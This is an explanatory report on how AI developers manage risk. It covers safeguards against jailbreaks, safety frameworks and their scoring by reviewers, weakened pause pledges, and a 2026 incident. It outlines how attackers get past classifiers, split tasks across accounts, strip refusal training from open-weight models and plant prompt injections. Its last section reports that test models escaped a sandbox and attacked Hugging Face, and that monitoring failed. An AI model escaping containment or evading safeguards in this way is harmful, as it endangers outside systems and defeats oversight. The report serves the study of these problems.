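# Risk management at AI developers and the strength of their safeguards against jailbreaks

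## What safeguards, jailbreaks and risk management are

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with a product, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has decided to accept. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and banks have done it for decades. The companies that train and offer general-purpose AI models ("developers"), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, started only in the past few years. They concentrate on severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control.

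Much of this work relies on safeguards, which are any measures that stop or detect harmful use of a model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, though testers differ on how wide the range has to be.

### A harmful request on its way through a hosted model

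Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can therefore check everything they type and everything the model answers.

The first safeguards apply at the account level, where a developer controls who can use a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large developers, describes staged release, in which a developer opens a new model to vetted security professionals and widens access later. Some developers also give trusted defenders stronger capabilities than the public gets. However, impostors can forge credentials to pass vetting, and small organisations without the staff to meet the requirements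 may lose access to a useful tool.

Next, a separate AI system called a safety classifier screens the request. It estimates the probability that the text seeks something harmful and blocks the text if that probability is above a chosen cut-off. Cyber requests are hard to classify because a defender testing her own network and a criminal testing somebody else's may ask the same question. A cut-off strict enough to stop the criminal then also blocks the defender, which is called over-blocking.

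If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still decline it because of refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of good responses, then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. Some developers aim for a partial answer, in which the model explains how to defend against ransomware but withholds the operational details. The Frontier Model Forum says such training changes "surface-level behaviors" without removing the underlying ability, so a model that declines to write ransomware still has the ability to write it.

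A classifier can screen the model's answers as well as users' questions, which matters because an innocent-looking question sometimes leads to a harmful answer. Developers can also add a probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal signals and can stop an answer before it is complete.

Monitoring happens afterwards and covers many conversations at once. An account that sends increasingly specific questions about breaking into computer systems may stand out even if no single question tripped a filter. By then, the person may already have the answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats monitoring mainly as a means of detection. How much it reduces the danger depends on whether someone then reviews the case, cuts off access or withdraws the model, and how quickly.

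### Where a jailbreak acts, and what it is not

A jailbreak targets the safeguards that respond to wording. The attacker looks for a prompt that the input classifier scores as harmless and that leads the model to give an answer the output classifier does not block. Developers stack several safeguards, a practice called defence in depth, so that the classifiers can still stop an attack that gets past the refusal training. Account checks and monitoring do not depend on the wording of any one prompt, but attackers can work around them too. The Frontier Model Forum mentions people who split a task into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. It also warns that testing each safeguard separately can miss failures that appear only when all of them run together.

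Prompt injection uses some of the same techniques as jailbreaking, but the user is usually the victim rather than the adversary. Someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads the material on the user's behalf follows them. A model that resists jailbreaks may still follow hidden instructions.

Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, because the developer publishes the model's files (its "weights") and anyone can download, run and alter them. Account checks, classifiers and monitoring run on the host's computers, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but further fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo it. Neither method requires a clever prompt, and the developer cannot patch or recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

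### The four steps, with cyberattacks as the example

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk management practices from older industries to AI. It has four steps: identifying the risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

To identify the risk, the developer reads the literature, has a red team (people it pays or invites to attack the system) look for dangers nobody had listed, and then writes out how an ability of the model could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues give an example in which a moderately resourced gang uses AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The developer needs to know the uplift, which is how much the model adds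 to what the gang could do with other available tools. Help with a step that used to stop most criminals matters far more than help with a step they already found easy.

Analysis and evaluation begin with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that nobody should exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time. In their fictional example, the tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Engineers can't use that figure in their daily work, so the developer translates it into two things it can measure. One is a sign of danger, such as the model solving 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The other is a sign of control, which in the fictional example is a grade for how well the company protects the model's files from theft. For jailbreaks, they suggest a score on a jailbreak test or the number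 of jailbroken interactions per month. The two signs form an if-then rule. If the model reaches the danger level, the controls must reach their required level, and if they cannot, development stops until they can.

Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and control determines the third. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no safeguards would carry a 4% yearly chance of the $500 million loss. This is its inherent risk. To meet a tolerance of 1%, the safeguards have to remove three quarters of that risk, and whatever they leave is the residual risk. If the next model raises the inherent risk to 20%, safeguards that still remove three quarters leave 5%, five times the tolerance. To get back to 1%, they would have to remove 95%. This example assumes that safeguards remove a fixed share of the risk, which may not hold in practice. Estimating the inherent risk is the hard part, and Campos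 and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real damage remains difficult.

Treating the risk means putting controls in place and checking that they keep working. Safety engineers prefer to design the hazard out, then to put guards around it, and only as a last resort to rely on instructions to users. Ziosi and colleagues take this order from an international standard. Guards come after design because people can defeat them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to designing the hazard out. Classifiers and account checks are guards.

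Governance determines who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, a named manager is responsible for the cyber risk, and a chief risk officer who is not responsible for it challenges the manager's decisions. The board oversees senior management, and auditors who report directly to the board test whether everyone does this in practice. These roles are separate because a manager with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether the launch should wait.

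### How safety frameworks arose and what they contain

Developers set out their version of these steps in safety frameworks. These are published policies on severe risks that name capability thresholds and the measures required at each one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The UK government also asked companies to publish their safety policies that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) followed.

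At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen firms pledged to follow a practice that three had already adopted. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to proceed only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The pledge is voluntary, and each company largely judges for itself whether a threshold has been crossed.

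Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six companies that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two others, IBM and Samsung, that had published different kinds of documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks date from 2025.

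METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Found in (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the model's files against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of the model in use | 12 |
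| Halting deployment | Conditions under which release must wait | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions under which development must stop | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underrate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How and when the policy changes | 12 |

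These counts show only whether an element is present. Reviewers separately grade how firmly a company has committed itself. Companies also revise their policies. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.3 by May.

Under OpenAI's cyber thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces them, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

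Most severe-risk frameworks deliberately leave out many of the things that can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that frameworks are most valuable where a model adds danger beyond what similarly effective tools already pose, and where the damage to public safety could be severe. Everyday fraud and biased hiring decisions often fall outside these frameworks.

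### Four yardsticks for "adequate"

People who disagree about whether a developer manages its risks adequately are often applying different standards. Four are common: the developer keeps its own commitments, matches the best practice of its peers, meets the norms of other hazardous industries, or shows that residual risk is below a stated tolerance. The Seoul signatories promised in one document to follow their own processes, implement current best practices and keep residual risk under their thresholds, but they did not promise to meet the norms of other hazardous industries, such as aviation or nuclear power.

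The easiest way to judge a developer's risk management is to check whether it keeps its own commitments, and breaking them has begun to have legal consequences. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The test is weak when commitments are vague, because a company that has written that it "may consider" a pause complies whether or not it pauses.

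Stelling and colleagues represent peer practice with a composite they call the peer ceiling. They scored every framework on 65 criteria and combined the best score any company had reached on each into one imaginary framework. Each piece is hard to dismiss as impractical, since at least one company has already adopted it. But the ceiling only reflects what the industry does now, so it is weak on any danger that all the companies neglect, and it falls if they all relax their standards.

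Hazardous industries offer an outside standard for judging how AI developers manage risk. The US aviation regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A common rule for risks in the middle range is to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Stelling and colleagues, whose benchmark draws on these industries, call it aspirational and grant that low scores partly reflect the AI industry's youth. But they also argue for holding AI developers to such a standard, because aviation became safe by learning from crashes and some harms from AI might be too large or too permanent to learn from in that way. Another difficulty is that people who attack safeguards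 adapt to them, unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue.

Showing that residual risk is below a stated tolerance is the most demanding option and comes closest to what the public presumably cares about. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum defends this choice by arguing that risk thresholds measure the right thing, but future risks are too uncertain for anyone to apply them reliably. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a loose proxy for risk, because how dangerous it is depends on who is trying to use it. They are also wary of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's previous one, because each release can add little to the last while the total risk keeps rising.

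A developer can therefore meet one standard and fail another. It may keep every promise in its framework and still take too much risk, because it set its thresholds so high that a dangerous model never reaches them. It may break a promise, say by skipping a test it had announced, and do no harm because the model was weak. The best company in the industry may fall well short of what a nuclear inspector would expect. A company may also have the committees and auditors that other industries require while its safeguards fail against the first competent attacker. Stelling and colleagues note that, under their method, a company would get credit for committing to outside audits even if the auditors lacked the expertise or independence to be useful. The reverse also happens when a company does careful work in private but writes little of it down.

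A developer that sets its own risk tolerance can choose a generous one, even if it demonstrates its residual risk. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through democratic processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, they think companies should at least state their tolerances openly and consult the public. Governments took a first step in this direction at the close of the Seoul summit, when 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government.

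## What reviewers find in company safety policies

Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can judge how much a company has promised. The most detailed grading comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave all of them low marks, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

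### How SaferAI scores a framework

Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist of what a framework should contain. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a sketchy treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% go to treatments with few or no gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which passage lowered it.

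The graders looked only at the frameworks. In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI had also counted research papers and model cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. It stopped counting them because a paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework sets out what the company commits to keep doing. Counting everything also favoured large companies, which publish more.

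The four dimensions (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) each count for a quarter of the total, but the weights below that level vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, applied SaferAI's criteria to five companies in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a scoring sheet from an earlier round. Under "decision-making" there are four equally weighted criteria: whether each risk has a named owner, whether managers have a risk committee, whether there is a procedure for deciding to go ahead with a model, and whether there is one for escalating incidents. Anthropic scored 25%, 0%, 75% and 75%, which averages to 44%. OpenAI scored 10%, 0%, 50% and 50%, which averages to 28%.

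Decision-making was a quarter of the governance score, and governance was a quarter of the total, so each of these four criteria carried one sixty-fourth of the overall score. A company with no risk committee would have gained about 1.6 points by setting up an exemplary one.

The twelve companies scored as follows in the full study.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
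|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
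| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score, but risk analysis and evaluation has the lowest top score. Ten of the twelve companies score below 22% on it. Companies should set their risk tolerance as part of this dimension, but none states one as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI comes closest on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability of such an event it would accept.

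### Safeguard thresholds at OpenAI and Meta

One criterion in this dimension that is directly relevant to jailbreaks is whether a company has described how good its safeguards against misuse must be once a model becomes dangerous.

OpenAI scores 75%, the highest mark. It names three targets: robustness (safeguards resist jailbreaks), usage monitoring (the company detects harmful activity), and trust-based access (the company restricts some capabilities to vetted users). Anthropic scores 50% because it describes the standard for one tier of dangerous models but not for the next. Meta scores 10%. It says it will reduce risk to "moderate levels" but does not define "moderate".

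The difference affects whether outsiders can hold the companies to their word. Someone who jailbreaks an OpenAI model can at least argue that the company has missed its robustness target, but with a Meta model there is no target to compare the result with.

Even OpenAI's target does not include a number. Stelling and colleagues have a related criterion for whether a company sets a measurable threshold, and they give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scores above 10% on this criterion. If a tester found a jailbreak that worked on one harmful request in twenty, nobody could tell from any of the twelve frameworks whether the developer had breached its own policy.

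The companies also say little about how they would show that their safeguards are good enough. The highest score on this is 25%, shared by six companies. Meta commits to stress-testing its safeguards, but only for models it is not considering for external release. Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, describe having outsiders verify the safeguards, and neither commits to it.

Companies are more exact about protecting their model files from theft than about preventing misuse. Amazon scores 74% on its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages that name encryption standards. The best score on safeguards against misuse is 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow protocols from ordinary cybersecurity, and that people who build safeguards against misuse have no comparable tradition.

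### What copying the best practice would achieve

A company that matched the best score on every criterion (the peer ceiling) would get 51%, almost three times the median.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and ten of the other eleven companies score 0% on that criterion. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leaders on safety. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from publicly criticising its safety record. Other companies face no technical barrier to adopting these measures.

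On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading on capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from smaller firms, or smaller firms may find it easy to make ambitious promises about dangerous models they are not close to building. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third.

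The published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis is probably too low. It is meant to be a composite of every company's best scores, so it ought to be higher than OpenAI's own score, which is also 28%. G42 beats OpenAI by 90% to 10% on describing how secure a dangerous model must be, and Google DeepMind beats it by 50% to 25% on justifying its thresholds. The overall figure of 51%, which is the average of the four ceilings, is therefore probably a little low too. Stelling and colleagues offer the low ceiling in risk analysis as a sign that good methods may not exist yet for anyone to adopt, but it should be interpreted with more caution.

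Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. In its next version, it replaced the example and the dates with "historical rates". Neither company gave clear reasons, so readers can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted more leeway. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

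### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. It groups that evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The two most relevant here are "safety frameworks", which covers what companies have promised, and "risk assessment", which covers the tests they have carried out on their current flagship models. The other four are current harms, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

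Seven outside experts assigned the grades, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise on an absolute scale from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
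|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI narrowly misses one, although the institute calls its grade a C+ in one passage. The leaders have improved only slowly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Small changes over that year don't mean much, because the institute has since added indicators and changed the panel slightly.

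The panel saw real work on risk assessment at the top three companies. These companies test versions of their models without refusal training to learn what the models can do when they don't refuse. They also bring in outside testers and pay people who report flaws. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and the institute ranks it first in risk assessment.

Nearly every company had the same three gaps. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Companies also disclosed little about the risks of using new models in-house before release. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad use inside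 the company.

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) said that the external reviewers were not truly independent. By the summer of 2026, the index's reviewers could give more detailed reasons. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish their findings.

Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. The panel judged Anthropic's the most detailed, and was most worried about how long the companies would keep their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause. Reviewers also objected that developers may relax their own rules if competitors don't apply similar ones. If every company may do this, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

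The reviewers were also unsure who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it's unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and Meta gives its board no stated power over deployment decisions. The reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI and concluded that its thresholds were effectively not binding.

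In April 2026, a smaller assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and the assessors called for stronger documentation and controls in areas that included risk assessment and the management of models after release. The practices may have come from Berkeley's own guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), but the eWeek article doesn't identify their source. It also gives no scores, so the Berkeley assessment can support little more than the general direction of the other two reviews.

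### Missing effort and missing methods

A company may get a low mark because it has not tried, or because nobody knows how to do what is being assessed. A catalogue by Ziosi and colleagues, a group convened largely from Oxford, helps to distinguish these cases. It lists the open problems in managing risks from advanced AI and gives each one a cause: scientists have not agreed on a method, AI does not fit the way other industries manage risk, or organisations fail to do what people agree they should.

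Risk standards ask a company to write down what its product is for and how people might abuse it. Most organisations do not list foreseeable misuses systematically, and reviewers class this as a failure to do what the standards ask. Researchers have published taxonomies of harm and methods for thinking through what an adversary would try, though these are less mature for the most capable models, whose abilities depend on what other software they are connected to. SaferAI found the same gap in companies' safety frameworks, where only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios.

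The companies' low scores on searching for risks that nobody has listed yet also seem to reflect a lack of effort. Eight of the twelve companies score 0% and the other four score 10%. Yet a 2022 Anthropic research paper described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new dangers instead of checking for known ones. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but its current framework does not.

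Most of the gaps in governance are also in practices long established in other industries, such as having risk officers and internal auditors, as banks and nuclear operators do. Among the twelve AI developers, the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven score 0% on internal audit.

Risk tolerance is harder to set because it requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A company can already define what it would count as a catastrophe, and xAI sets a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from certain attacks. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates because they know the aircraft and what it will be used for. A general-purpose model has many uses, and other firms retrain it and build it into products its developer has never seen. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list those dependencies.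 They class this as a mismatch with traditional risk management, which extra diligence by one company would not fix.

The usual decision-making tools, such as cost-benefit analysis, help little when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price. Climate planners use robust decision making, in which they test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. This method is largely untested for decisions about releasing AI models.

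The lack of a threshold for jailbreaks is a failure of effort, since a company could promise tomorrow that attacks on a named test will succeed less than 1% of the time. But the company could not yet show that 1% is low enough, largely because methods for justifying such a number are lacking. If an attacker can retry freely and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether the resulting harm is tolerable depends on who the attackers are, how many of them there are and how soon the company notices.

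The science is most clearly missing for protection against models that escape human control, where SaferAI's median score is 6%. There is no working solution for companies to copy. Anthropic says it will develop an affirmative case for safety, and Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches.

SaferAI's scale treats all of these gaps alike, so a company gets the same zero for having no auditor as for lacking a technique that nobody has invented. The low governance scores therefore reflect worse on the companies than equally low scores on loss of control. This distinction is rough, though, because Ziosi and colleagues do not cover governance, and they warn that a topic with few listed problems may just be poorly understood.

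### How far to trust the grades

Reviewing a company's policies doesn't show whether it follows them. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card after it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The problem affects the index less because its panel also considers tests, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. But the institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true.

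Reviewers also have trouble telling whether a company lacks a practice or just hasn't described it. Google DeepMind scored 11% for governance. The company used to name the three internal councils that review its safety decisions, but its next framework referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score. The councils may still be meeting as before. The Future of Life Institute also says it has difficulty distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice.

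SaferAI replies that companies ought to publish these things, because outsiders can only hold a company to what it has written down. That is a good reason to mark companies down for not publishing when judging accountability, but a much weaker reason to conclude that a company that publishes less runs greater risks.

The scoring is somewhat unstable. SaferAI released an earlier round of scores in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives scores from that month on SaferAI's criteria. Meta scored 33% for risk identification then and 23% in the full study. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the drop probably reflects a change in grading rather than in Meta's framework. If a score on one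 dimension can move by ten points, the one-point overall gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means nothing, and neither does Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind. The gap between 34% and 8% is much harder to explain by differences in grading.

Some of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and the institute dates the update to July 2026.

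The institute sent all nine companies a survey for the index. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and they hold the four lowest places. Companies that neglect safety may also be more likely to ignore surveys about it, or reviewers may have had less favorable information about the companies that didn't answer. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators. The effect can't be very large in every case, however, since Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud.

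The institute also campaigns on AI risk. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could reject that call and still manage its present models well. Rejecting it would probably lower its grade only slightly, because the indicator is one of ten in one of six domains and would make up a sixtieth of the total if reviewers weighted everything equally.

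The choice of reviewers may matter more. The institute selected the panel and looked for people without conflicts of interest, but several of them are known for warning publicly about AI or advocating regulation. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ reflects seven similar grades or an average of very different ones. SaferAI's published reasoning is easier to check.

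### Where the reviews agree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the index. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, and differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta. The index scores Google DeepMind well above Meta. SaferAI scores them almost equally because Meta makes more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind more often says what it may do. Meta does worse in assessments that use a wider range of evidence. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

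Some of this agreement counts for less because the reviews are not fully independent. The institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks domain, but the institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The two were therefore bound to notice many of the same faults, including the lack of numerical thresholds. Trager, who sat on the institute's panel, also co-wrote the Oxford paper with staff from SaferAI and Berkeley.

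The agreement about independent checks is stronger, because the institute assessed them separately in its risk assessment domain and considered what companies had done. SaferAI found that none of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and it scored all twelve 0%. The institute's panel looked at the testing itself and found that almost no company's safety evaluations had undergone a genuinely independent review. Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports requires no scientific advance, so any of the twelve could do it now.

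## What developers did when their rules were tested

Safety frameworks required little of companies while their models were weak. In 2026, models became capable enough for the rules to interfere with training and releases. By that summer, four leading developers had loosened their written promises to stop work. But two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, did stop some work after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

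### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards and security measures. These had to keep risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it fell short, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's wording was milder than its reputation. The system "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to the original sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

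Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February and dropped the commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies on published roadmaps of its safety work and reports on its models' risks, and says the new policy makes its decisions more transparent and accountable.

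Its main argument is that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and its competitors carry on, the pause may do little except give them the lead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls this reasoning in its account of OpenAI's later delay.

Anthropic also drew on more than two years of using the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises the company's verdict as mixed. The policy had pushed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it had not produced agreement on how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. A pause rule is hard to apply without a trigger that people can recognise, because a company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold has to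 either pause on a suspicion or argue against pausing.

Critics think the new policy makes the second outcome too easy. Thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will go ahead whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and that the old text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepted that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the copy posted to LessWrong, an online forum, replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself.

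The employee is right about the text, but the exception removes most of the pledge's value. A company with no close rivals loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs a pledge to do so. People wanted the pledge for when competitors were pressing ahead.

The *AI Safety Index* panel saw similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It called them "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The written pledges were therefore a poor guide to what any of these companies would do in an emergency.

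### Models under test that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, to test how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped, and hundreds of agents (models working through a task on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

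OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards because refusals would have kept it from measuring how well the models could attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company was relying on the sandbox to contain them. Since nobody had to jailbreak the models, the incident is evidence about how well OpenAI isolates and supervises them during tests, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the safeguards on its public products resist an attacker. The same is true of many of the year's other incidents.

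Supervision failed as well as isolation. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If that is right, an attentive person had more than a day to prevent the breach. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an attack it had already studied, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

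OpenAI also says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards it was using on public products in July would have prevented the incident. If true, this is reassuring about the models its customers use, but it reflects badly on OpenAI's management, because the company already had adequate protection and chose to test dangerous abilities without it.

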